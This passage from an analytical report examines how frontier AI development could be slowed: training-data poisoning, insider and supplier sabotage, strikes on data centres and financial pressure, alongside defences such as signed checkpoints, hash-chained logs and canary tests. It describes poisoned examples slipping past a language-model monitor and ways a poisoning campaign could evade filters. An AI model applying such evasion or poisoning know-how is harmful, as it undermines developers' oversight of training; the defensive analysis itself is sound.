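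It is harder to say whether poisoning would favour careless developers. Grace describes the worry that lawful pressure may discourage the most careful companies and let reckless ones overtake them. Poisoning could have the opposite effect, because a company that trains on anything it finds would absorb more of the bad text. However, careful companies would spend more on filtering. Small developers and open projects might suffer most, because they depend on public archives and cannot afford large teams to clean them. Poisoning could therefore strengthen the position of the few companies that Poison Fountain's founders most want to stop.

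Because Poison Fountain is public, AI developers can also collect its output and train a filter to recognise it. Zhang's team downloaded 2,000 responses, and any AI company could do the same. Supporters can point out that the service writes something new for each request, and 98% of the 2,000 responses were unique, so a list of known documents would catch very little. A trained filter would instead look for shared features of style or typical kinds of error, though frequent new versions of Poison Fountain could make those features harder to learn. No one appears to have published a test of such a filter. To evade one, the campaign would have to keep changing its output for as long as developers kept collecting it.

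## Insiders, contractors and software suppliers

Some employees of an AI developer can choose what data it collects and see what its filters remove, which people who poison web pages cannot do. Contractors who write training examples and companies that supply the developer's software also have access that outsiders lack. Most publicly known misuse of such access has been theft or spying. The main exception is a 2024 case in which ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, accused an intern of disrupting its model training.

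### What inside access changes

Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check their post-training data, which is mostly private, less carefully than web text. They argue that companies know strangers try to poison the web but may underestimate the danger from their own staff. They give no measurements to support this. A small dataset is easier to read through, but reading may not be enough. In Phantom Transfer, an experiment Banerjee and Aarne cite, poisoned post-training examples got past a language model even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

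Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in 2028 in which foreign intelligence officers steal engineers' credentials and study the company's filters before poisoning public code. Knowing the filters would help the attackers get poisoned code past them, so a company that protected its datasets but not its filters would still be exposed.

Someone with access to a developer's storage could also alter a model's weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne consider this easy to detect, because the loss would jump above the value recorded at the last checkpoint. They worry more about an attacker replacing the whole model with a poisoned version that seems normal. An attacker could instead introduce bugs into training software to slow a developer down, and engineers could easily mistake these for ordinary bugs. Banerjee and Aarne call such attacks "quite plausible", especially in an arms race between the United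 States and China, but their report does not cover them.

### The ByteDance case

ByteDance dismissed the intern, a doctoral student, in August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the company confirmed the dismissal in October, after posts about it spread on Chinese social media. According to Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*, ByteDance said in a statement that the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. The company also informed the intern's university and industry associations.

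In November, news emerged that ByteDance was suing the former intern in a Beijing court. TechNode (2024) reported that the company was seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with the project's code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources.

The scale of the damage is disputed. Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* says the company dismissed rumours of losses involving millions of dollars and thousands of graphics processors, the chips used for training. ByteDance also said its official projects and other business were unaffected. A company has reason to play down such damage in public but to claim as much as it can in court, so the $1.1 million it is suing for is probably no less than the losses it could document. That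 is only about 0.0005% of ByteDance's value, which Fortune says investors put at $220 billion.

Insurance Journal (2024) noted that Chinese companies rarely sue interns, especially for so much money. No judgment or settlement appears to be public, so the allegations remain unproven. If they are true, one intern disrupted a research team's work over a period of up to two months. Nothing published suggests that this delayed or weakened any model ByteDance released.

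### Contractors and shared software

Developers buy some of their post-training data from companies that hire doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to write and assess examples. One of these companies is Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). In spring 2026, Mercor suffered a breach that began with third-party software.

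A hacking group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect their software to AI services. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that two corrupted releases were online for about 40 minutes on 24 March. LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner they used when building releases. The security firm Snyk says that programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. At three million a day, 40 minutes would bring about 83,000 downloads, though many would have been older, safe releases.

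Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Mercor did not answer questions about that claim. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) says the hackers may also have learned how Mercor's customers train their models. Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations.

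The attackers altered LiteLLM, but they designed the code to steal credentials and spread, not to damage models. Reports on the Mercor breach describe only theft and do not mention anyone changing training examples before a developer received them. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because someone who can copy a dataset may also be able to edit it. A customer that had kept hashes from before the breach could check its data against them.

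Meta suspended its work with Mercor because of the breach, but in July Mercor told investors that it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation the previous October. There is no public evidence that the suspension slowed the development of any of Meta's models.

Two other incidents in 2026 involved suppliers:

- Hackers stole credentials from Fireworks AI, which helps companies use open models, and took personal data about Uber drivers. Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) counts at least 7,870 people affected in three US states. Fireworks blamed a group that steals access to AI models in order to use or sell it. The reports describe theft and do not mention altered models.
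- Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, through access that the company had given to a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on AI companies' security, says this happened in April, on the day Anthropic began a limited release. It describes people using a model without permission, not changing it.

In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025) warned that stolen research secrets allow attackers to plan better-informed sabotage. Thiergart helps lead a group of about 40 people developing security measures that could protect AI companies from the most capable states. Nobody has publicly linked the data taken from Mercor to later sabotage.

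### Two incidents in October 2026

On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in the company's executive conference room. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September, about two days after it was installed. Its contents were encrypted. According to prosecutors, the room regularly hosted discussions of unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The engineer has made a first appearance in federal court and is presumed innocent unless convicted.

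Prosecutors have accused an OpenAI engineer of spying with a recorder hidden in a meeting room, but not of changing data, code or models. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign of anyone gaining access to its model weights.

Later that month, a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its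 bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

Cathedral was looking for weaknesses and did not try to damage anything. Its success shows that a supplier's software can be a way into a frontier developer's offices, but not that the same route leads to the training systems. An automated news summary, AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), says that Anthropic detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and closed off the access that day.

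### Controls inside the company

Developers can make sabotage harder by separating duties, so that nobody can both make an important change and approve it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people's approval before anyone alters a dataset, updates a filter or releases a model. Reviewers do not have to catch everything to be useful. If they noticed half of all harmful changes, the chance of eight such changes all getting through would be

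0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004

or about 0.4%. This assumes that the reviews are independent. A reviewer who trusts a colleague and approves everything without reading it might miss all eight.

Companies can sign checkpoints, the saved copies of a model, to detect tampering. When a checkpoint is saved, software computes its hash and signs the hash with a secret key. Before anyone releases the model or resumes training from that copy, software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has swapped or edited the file. But a valid signature shows only that the file is the one the company saved. If an insider had already corrupted the data or training code, the company would sign a damaged model.

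Checking a model while it trains is harder, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare them with. In principle, a developer could save the model after each step so that auditors could later repeat the run and look for differences. For a model with one trillion parameters of two bytes each, trained for 100,000 steps, the saved weights alone would fill 200,000 terabytes. Repeated runs also tend to differ slightly even when nobody has tampered with them. Banerjee and Aarne want more research on both problems.

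Tamper-evident logs record who changed what. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the one before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*entry*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, and *h*ₙ is the hash stored with entry *n*. If someone rewrites an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used in the next entry. An insider who controlled the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the company also needs to keep a copy of the latest one somewhere that person cannot reach. Logs do not prevent sabotage, but they help investigators find the damage and choose a safe checkpoint. They can also clear a wrongly suspected employee.

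Engineers can check whether anyone has weakened the filters by planting samples that the filters should reject. Banerjee and Aarne call this canary testing. It works only for kinds of poison that the company already knows about.

The LiteLLM attack did not affect customers who ran the project's official packaged version, because that package installs specific versions of the software it depends on instead of automatically fetching the newest. This precaution is simple, but it also delays urgent security fixes until someone updates the chosen versions.

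Vetting means checking people before they get sensitive access, and sometimes again afterwards. It may reveal a false identity or a link to a foreign intelligence service, but an initial check cannot reveal a grievance that develops later, such as the one ByteDance alleged. Thiergart also wants companies to treat AI models as a new kind of insider. AI agents now write much of the code at the leading developers, so the approval rules have to cover them too. Two approvals would offer little protection if both came from copies of the same compromised model.

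### RAND's security levels

The most widely used scale for AI companies' security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. After interviews with 32 experts, RAND (2024) set out five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, based on the attackers that a company could probably withstand:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
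| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority |

RAND wrote the levels to prevent theft and explicitly left out attacks on a model's integrity and availability. Some of its recommendations depend on the size of the weights, which can run to terabytes. Limiting how much data can leave a building makes such a large file difficult to steal, but does nothing to stop an employee from making a small change to the training code. Other recommendations help against both theft and tampering, including giving fewer people access, running insider-threat programmes and hiring outsiders to test the defences. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, says that some security measures would also help against data poisoning and secret loyalties.

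Outsiders can only estimate developers' security levels. That post calls Google DeepMind's claim to have reached level 2 credible. It places OpenAI slightly higher, as a guess, and disputes xAI's claim that it can stop a motivated attacker without state support. In May 2025, Thiergart put most frontier developers between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4 and some much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after the Mythos Preview incident, puts them broadly at level 3.

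The later estimate is slightly higher, but the difference may reflect the judges more than any improvement. Developers publish too little for others to check. Even a confirmed level 3 would only be indirect evidence about sabotage, because a company could stop insiders from copying its weights but still let them edit its training data unobserved.

In 2024, RAND considered it impossible to protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers, as level 5 requires, and said that the necessary measures might take five years to develop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls intended to achieve level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staffing, because these take years to plan.

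### The cost to research and trust

Controls like these slow research. A hypothetical developer that spends $10 billion a year on research and loses 2% of its output to security procedures loses $200 million worth of research a year. If the only benefit were preventing ruined training runs worth $1 billion each, the procedures would have to prevent one about every five years to justify that cost. They would be worth more if they also stopped thefts and hidden backdoors, and less if simpler controls would have caught the same attacks.

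Secrecy between teams is especially harmful to productivity. Thiergart thinks that the strict compartments used in American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be practical, because researchers need to share ideas to keep up with competitors. Banerjee and Aarne warn that compartments also create a security risk, because they concentrate power in the few people who still understand the whole system, and any of those people could do more harm than an ordinary employee.

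Government-style vetting has similar problems. Thiergart says that American security clearances take too long for the industry and that a very high proportion of its technical staff are not US citizens, including some whom their employers could not replace. Excluding them would itself set a developer back. Thiergart would rather design new checks that people of any nationality could pass.

The effect on trust is harder to judge, and no one seems to have published a measurement of it among AI researchers. Close surveillance could make honest employees feel like suspects and discourage them from reporting their own mistakes, which would make accidental faults harder to find. It could also create grievances, which Banerjee and Aarne list among the motives for insider attacks. Rules that apply to everyone, such as requiring a second approval for every important change, are less likely to cause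 resentment than monitoring people because of their nationality or opinions. Such rules also bind executives, as long as executives cannot waive them.

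## Attacks on data centres, power and chip supply

An attacker can damage the data centres that run a developer's models, their power supply or the factories that make its chips without access to the developer's data, code or staff. In March 2026, Iranian drones disabled most of an Amazon cloud region, and six months later Amazon still could not restore all of it. But there is no public evidence that this or any other physical attack has delayed a frontier model.

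### Training a model and serving its users

In a training run, all the chips work on one model. At each step they process different pieces of text, then combine their results before any can continue, so one failed chip can hold up the rest. The chips need very fast connections, so developers usually put them in one building or in several close together. The site also needs a large, steady supply of power. If the power fails, the run stops until engineers can restart it from a checkpoint.

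Serving users is easier to spread out, because a developer can copy a finished model to many sites and each copy answers questions independently. If one site fails, the developer can send its users to another, although answers may be slower if that site is already busy.

Serving users from a nearby data centre also reduces delays. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) estimates that a signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 milliseconds from the east coast of the United States. These delays do not affect users while a model is being trained, so developers can train wherever they find enough power.

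An outage at a serving site can therefore leave people unable to use a chatbot for hours without harming the model. Users might not notice an outage at a training site, but it could delay the next model.

### The Iranian strikes on Amazon

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS rents computing power to businesses, governments and AI developers. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports AWS's statement that the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water used to put out fires caused further damage.

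Amazon Web Services (AWS) groups its data centres into regions. Each region has at least three zones with separate power, cooling and network connections, so the others can keep working if one fails. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes took two of the three zones in the Emirates offline, and that the Bahrain region lost one zone to a power problem. The Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building in Bahrain* says that more than 109 Amazon services in the Emirates failed or ran poorly. Several large banks, two payment companies, the delivery and taxi app Careem and the data company Snowflake reported disruption.

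Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS runs computing for the US military there. AWS declined to comment. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether any of the three sites did military work. It suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life. Soliman similarly thinks the strikes were meant to raise doubts about the region's AI plans. Iran's own statements were about its enemies' military and intelligence work, not slowing AI development.

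Iran attacked again while Amazon was making repairs. It hit an Amazon facility in Bahrain on 1 April, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that in July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain after Iran said it had struck them with missiles.

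In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore anything customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. The company said that most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for reopening. The repeated strikes on Bahrain make it impossible to say how much of the loss there dates from 1 March.

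### Whether the strikes affected AI development

No AI developer appears to have reported losing a training run or a model in the strikes. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including intelligence work that uses Anthropic's Claude, but Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, says it is not known whether the strikes affected any military computing. If they did, they would have interrupted the use of a finished model rather than the development of a new one.

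Claude suffered a widespread outage on 2 March, the day after the first strikes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage* (2026) reports that most affected users got errors when they tried to log in. Anthropic attributed the problem to "unprecedented demand". The blogger Vonng argues that the strikes were not to blame, because they came much earlier than the outage and the models kept working while the log-in systems failed. Vonng is an outsider working from the symptoms, but those symptoms fit high demand better than damage to a distant data centre.

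The strikes may have had more effect on plans for new data centres. State-backed companies in the Emirates are building an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power, of which OpenAI expected to take one. In September, Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that nobody had signed a lease well over a year after the campus was announced.

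The war is not the only possible reason. Fattah and colleagues note that OpenAI has also pulled back from sites in other countries. OpenAI and the campus's developer both have an interest in sounding confident. OpenAI says it is making good progress in the Emirates, and the developer says the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned total, will be ready on time in the last quarter of 2026.

Soliman argues that the attacks did not deter anyone who mattered, because the Gulf still has cheap energy, a useful location and governments willing to invest for decades. An adviser to data centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that local investors were undeterred but some foreign ones preferred to wait. If OpenAI went elsewhere, it would lose time and perhaps cheap power, but it would keep the models it had already trained and could build the same capacity in another country.

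### Attacks by activists and individuals

Attacks by people opposed to AI have done much less damage to the industry, and some have mainly hurt people with no connection to it. On 3 January 2026, arsonists burned power cables in south-west Berlin and cut off about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses. Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* reports that the Volcano Group, a far-left network, claimed responsibility and said its targets were the fossil fuel economy and "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI.

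OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026) estimates that about 100,000 people lost power, and reports that the blackout affected 74 care homes. Engineers completed a temporary repair on 7 January. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation, but police had made no arrests by 9 January. The published accounts mention no damage to an AI developer or its computers.

The group apologised to poorer residents and later said that, had it known the consequences, it would have chosen a warmer time of year. In a separate statement, people who said they had belonged to the original group in 2011 disowned the attack because their own targets had been military, not services that ordinary people depend on. According to OSW, the authorities have confirmed that the group's claim of responsibility is genuine, but the individuals who wrote it remain unknown. Nobody has been able to verify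 that the statement disowning the attack came from former members. If it did, then even people who defend sabotage disagree about whether a winter blackout is an acceptable way to oppose technology.

Several attacks followed within a few days in April. On 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home but unhurt. Broadband Breakfast's *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis* reports that Gibson had voted on 1 April to rezone land for a data centre. The measure had already passed by six votes to two, so the shooting came too late to influence it.

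On 7 April, attackers in Italy and France used incendiary devices against a university technology centre under construction and electrical equipment that supplied weapons factories, according to ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre. Anarchist cells claimed both attacks and objected to the links between technology, research and war. The attacks are part of a wider opposition to military technology, in which AI is only one concern.

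Three days later, a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Citing court documents, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* says the suspect was carrying kerosene and a list of AI executives, board members and investors with their home addresses. Investigators also found writings that warned of human extinction from the race to build advanced AI. There is no sign that the alleged attack slowed OpenAI's work.

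In mid-September, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti on a Montreal building belonging to Mila, Quebec's AI research institute. One message read "burn the data centers". Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, says that a nearby AI company's building was also vandalised. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman they found near the scene and released her without conditions. Wilkins mentions no damage to computers or research, despite the word "ransack" in the headline.

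The data centre attack with the widest reported effect took place during Nepal's 2025 protests over corruption, unemployment and inequality, when demonstrators set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country. The attack had little to do with AI, but the Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) warns that AI sites could become similar symbolic targets. It also found a growing number of online threats to sabotage data centres. Most people who post such threats never act on them, so the number of threats is a poor predictor of attacks.

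GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, sees the events of April as part of a quiet escalation over several years, not a sudden change. That seems fair, but researchers have only a few serious cases to judge from. No one appears to have published an estimate of how much development time or money AI companies lost to the attacks. Heatmap's *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?* says the Indianapolis shooting frightened the industry, which could lead companies to spend more on security.

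Most opposition to data centres is lawful, though the Miami Herald reports that a small but growing share of opponents have turned to intimidation. Peaceful opponents have probably held up more construction than violent ones, because they can persuade officials to refuse permits and voters to reject projects.

Police and journalists do not always distinguish people who oppose data centres from people who sabotage them. For *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a document showing that Philadelphia police search social media for posts opposing AI data centres. The First Amendment to the US constitution protects such speech. Police have good reason to look for threats, but opposing a data centre is not a threat. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman,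 2026) covers both threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. Refusing to stop speaking at a council meeting may break a rule, but it is not sabotage.

### Gwern's argument about chip factories

Attackers would have far fewer targets to choose from among chip factories than among data centres. The essayist Gwern, in *Slowing Moore’s Law*, argues that governments could therefore slow the progress of computing by acting on the factories. Most of the essay's industry figures are more than ten years old. Its main subject is how to delay brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer, which some people consider a danger to humanity. The argument has four steps:

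1. The pace of hardware development affects what kinds of software people can create, including AI.
2. A small number of very expensive factories make the world's chips.
3. States could disrupt those factories, but small groups such as terrorists could not.
4. Control over the factories therefore gives a state some control over the pace of computing.

Gwern mostly has regulation in mind but also mentions military action. The essay does not argue that anyone should slow computing. Gwern acknowledges that doing so would cause deaths by holding back economic growth, and says the case for accepting that harm would have to be very strong.

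Gwern argues that the cost of a modern chip factory makes it impractical for companies to respond to attacks by building many small factories in different places. A new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, but by 2015 the Taiwanese company TSMC was planning one for more than $26 billion. Companies have to make enormous numbers of chips to recover that cost, so small factories would make each chip more expensive, which would also slow progress.

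The second step of the argument is stronger now than when Gwern wrote the essay. Gwern cites a count of 20 companies that could make chips by an old process and only five that could use the newest process in 2012. Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced processors in large numbers, and TSMC makes most of those used for AI. By contrast, Amazon alone has 39 cloud regions with at least three zones each, which makes at least 117 zones. The three zones that went offline on 1 March were at most 2.6% of Amazon's total.

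However, developers train frontier models at sites that are much larger and fewer than ordinary data centres. Soliman estimates that one gigawatt of AI computing costs $30 billion to $50 billion, more than TSMC's planned factory. If developers concentrate their training in a few sites of that size, losing one could set a company back seriously, though its rivals would still have theirs.

The distinction between states and terrorists is harder to test, because none of the attacks in 2026 was on a chip factory. States can close a factory by law, block its supplies or bomb it repeatedly. Small groups would have to do lasting damage to a very large, guarded site that its owner and government would have every reason to repair. The year's events fit this view, since Iran disabled parts of a cloud network for more than six months, while the worst attack by activists cut off power for days.

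Soliman writes that China has threatened Taiwan for decades, yet investors stayed and Taiwan built the most heavily fortified technology industry in the world. Threats alone, even from a state, may therefore make a government protect its factories better. But Taiwan's record does not show that its factories would keep working during a war. Gwern thinks a conflict between China and Taiwan would at least interrupt chip deliveries to the rest of the world.

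Even a complete halt in chip production would leave existing chips working. As an invented example, if AI companies owned ten million chips and expected to add five million in the next year, closing the factories for that year would leave them with a third fewer chips than planned. They could still train models on the ten million they had and keep improving their training methods. Gwern similarly argues that slower hardware would delay brain emulation more than AI built on better algorithms. Phones, cars and medical equipment also need chips, so a halt would do widespread damage outside AI, probably including in the attacker's own country.

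### Spare capacity and protection

Cloud companies protect their services by keeping spare capacity in each region. If a region has *n* zones and has to keep running after losing *k* of them, the capacity it needs, compared with what it normally uses, is

*n* / (*n* − *k*)

A service spread across three zones needs 1.5 times its normal capacity to survive the loss of one zone, and three times its normal capacity to survive the loss of two. Amazon planned for the loss of one. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain spread across several zones and exceeded what Amazon's services were designed to withstand. Zones in one region are within 100 kilometres of each other so that they can exchange data quickly. That distance protects against most fires and equipment failures but offers less protection in a war.

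Power companies use spare capacity in a similar way. Stromnetz Berlin's *Power supplies to 4,000 more customers and 180 businesses were restored* (2026) describes how the grid operator reconnected homes through other parts of its network before it had repaired the cables. Amazon says its data centres have backup power, water and network connections, but backups inside a building cannot help much if the building is badly damaged.

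Copies of data are much cheaper than spare computers. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up about two terabytes. A full checkpoint is several times larger because it includes other information the training software needs, but storing it in another country still costs very little compared with the training run. After the strikes, customers with usable copies elsewhere could recover, but those who had stored everything in the worst-hit zones could not.

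A developer with a safe checkpoint would still need somewhere to resume training. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is. If a developer lost its training site with 40 days of work left and could find only half as many chips elsewhere, the remaining training would take about 80 days, plus the time needed to move. Keeping a second gigawatt of chips idle would avoid most of that delay but cost another $30 billion to $50 billion. Borrowing chips that normally serve users would be more practical, although customers would get slower answers or lower usage limits.

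Some customers, such as governments, cannot move their work abroad so easily. RUSI points out that governments may have to change their laws before essential services can run in another country. They would also come to depend on that country and on the foreign companies that own its data centres. Keeping everything at home gives a government more control but leaves its services exposed if the country is attacked.

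Physical protection can reduce the need to move. Amazon's fences, guards, cameras and alarms are designed to keep out intruders, not missiles. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, told Fattah and colleagues that walls and protection for servers could add 5% to 7% to the cost of a data centre. If that applied to the full cost of a one-gigawatt AI site, it would add $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion. The company has an interest in making protection sound affordable, and its estimate may not include the chips. The Emirates are also considering underground data centres.

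Air defence is another option. Soliman reports that by 6 May, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and that defenders had stopped about 93% of the missiles and 95% of the drones. Soliman concludes that defending AI data centres is feasible. But the other 150 missiles and 253 drones got through, and on 1 March direct hits on two buildings were enough to disrupt banks across the Emirates. Dedicated defences around each large site might do better, but their cost would add to the price of computing.

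Soliman also recommends spreading AI capacity across several sites instead of one enormous campus. This would suit the computers that serve users, which already work independently, better than it would suit training, because chips that are far apart take longer to combine their results. Developers would have to accept slower training or redesign their software so that distant sites exchange data less often.

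## Boycotts, lawsuits and pressure on investors

Spare chips, guards and a second training site cost money, which most frontier developers have to raise from others. Opponents can lawfully try to make that money scarcer or harder to spend by persuading customers to leave, investors to sell, judges to intervene or towns to refuse data centres. Towns have stopped or delayed some construction, but no one has shown that any of these methods has held back a frontier model.

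### Spending ahead of revenue

A developer pays for chips, buildings and staff long before it can sell the resulting models. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but it still had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's view that the company "remains far off from profitability".

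OpenAI therefore lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, compared with about $1.50 in the previous quarter. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, notes that the adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay and that an operating loss is not the same as the cash that left the company.

Investors have to cover much of the gap, and what they charge for it depends on how much they think OpenAI is worth. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), the company is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has put off any public listing until 2027. To raise the equivalent of one quarter's loss, it would have to sell this fraction of itself:

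10.9 / 1,250 ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%. If investors valued OpenAI at half as much, the same money would cost its owners about 1.7%. A campaign that made investors more pessimistic would raise the cost of capital in this way well before it cut off the supply.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, calls Anthropic profitable, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. But the company is vulnerable because it has promised to spend far more than its customers have promised to pay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports commitments of at least $475 billion to cloud companies, and as much as $750 billion including leased chips. Anthropic owes much of this however little its customers use its models, and many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

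In June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, or 1.4% of $750 billion. Anthropic has tried to narrow the gap by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. It also tells investors that it expects its growth to slow.

Data centre builders also depend on Anthropic's promises. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies own the sites and borrow against the rent they expect from Anthropic. If lenders came to doubt that Anthropic could pay, some of those sites might never open, even though Anthropic had borrowed nothing for them.

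Insurance is another limit. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An uninsured company would have to pay for the damage itself, and its investors would probably demand a higher return for the risk. The warning concerns the possible size of a disaster and does not show that campaigners have persuaded insurers not to cover AI companies.

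Anthropic's IPO filing also warns that the company's views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by disappointed shareholders, so a long list of risks is weak evidence of how likely each one is.

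### Consumer boycotts

A boycott of chatbots affects only part of a developer's revenue. Businesses that pay by usage supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's president says businesses now provide more than half of its revenue. If a million people cancelled $20-a-month ChatGPT subscriptions, OpenAI would lose $60 million a quarter, or 0.6% of its third-quarter revenue, and would save some of the cost of serving them.

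The boycott with the clearest measured effect took place at the end of February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply models to the US military. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT. According to Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, people in the United States removed the app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Many people switched to Claude, which became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the country. These new users probably contributed to the surge in demand that Anthropic blamed for its outage on 2 March.

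The campaign embarrassed OpenAI and helped a competitor, but the industry as a whole kept most of the customers. OpenAI's later growth suggests the losses were small or temporary, but nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the boycott, so a lasting effect remains possible.

People who are angry at a company also do not always leave it. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that many users were furious when OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February. In August, OpenAI said its advertising business was on course to earn $1 billion a year.

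Anthropic lost the federal government as a customer, a much larger loss than any consumer campaign could cause. The company had refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models, and in February President Trump announced that he had ordered every federal agency to give them up. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the company is challenging in court with mixed results so far. Although the pressure came from the government, this is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a major buyer leaves. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 1,300% in the first half of the year, to $16.28 billion.

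The dispute may have cost the company sales that do not appear in those figures. Nolan reports that Anthropic thinks the conflict could damage its reputation however the case ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

### Divestment

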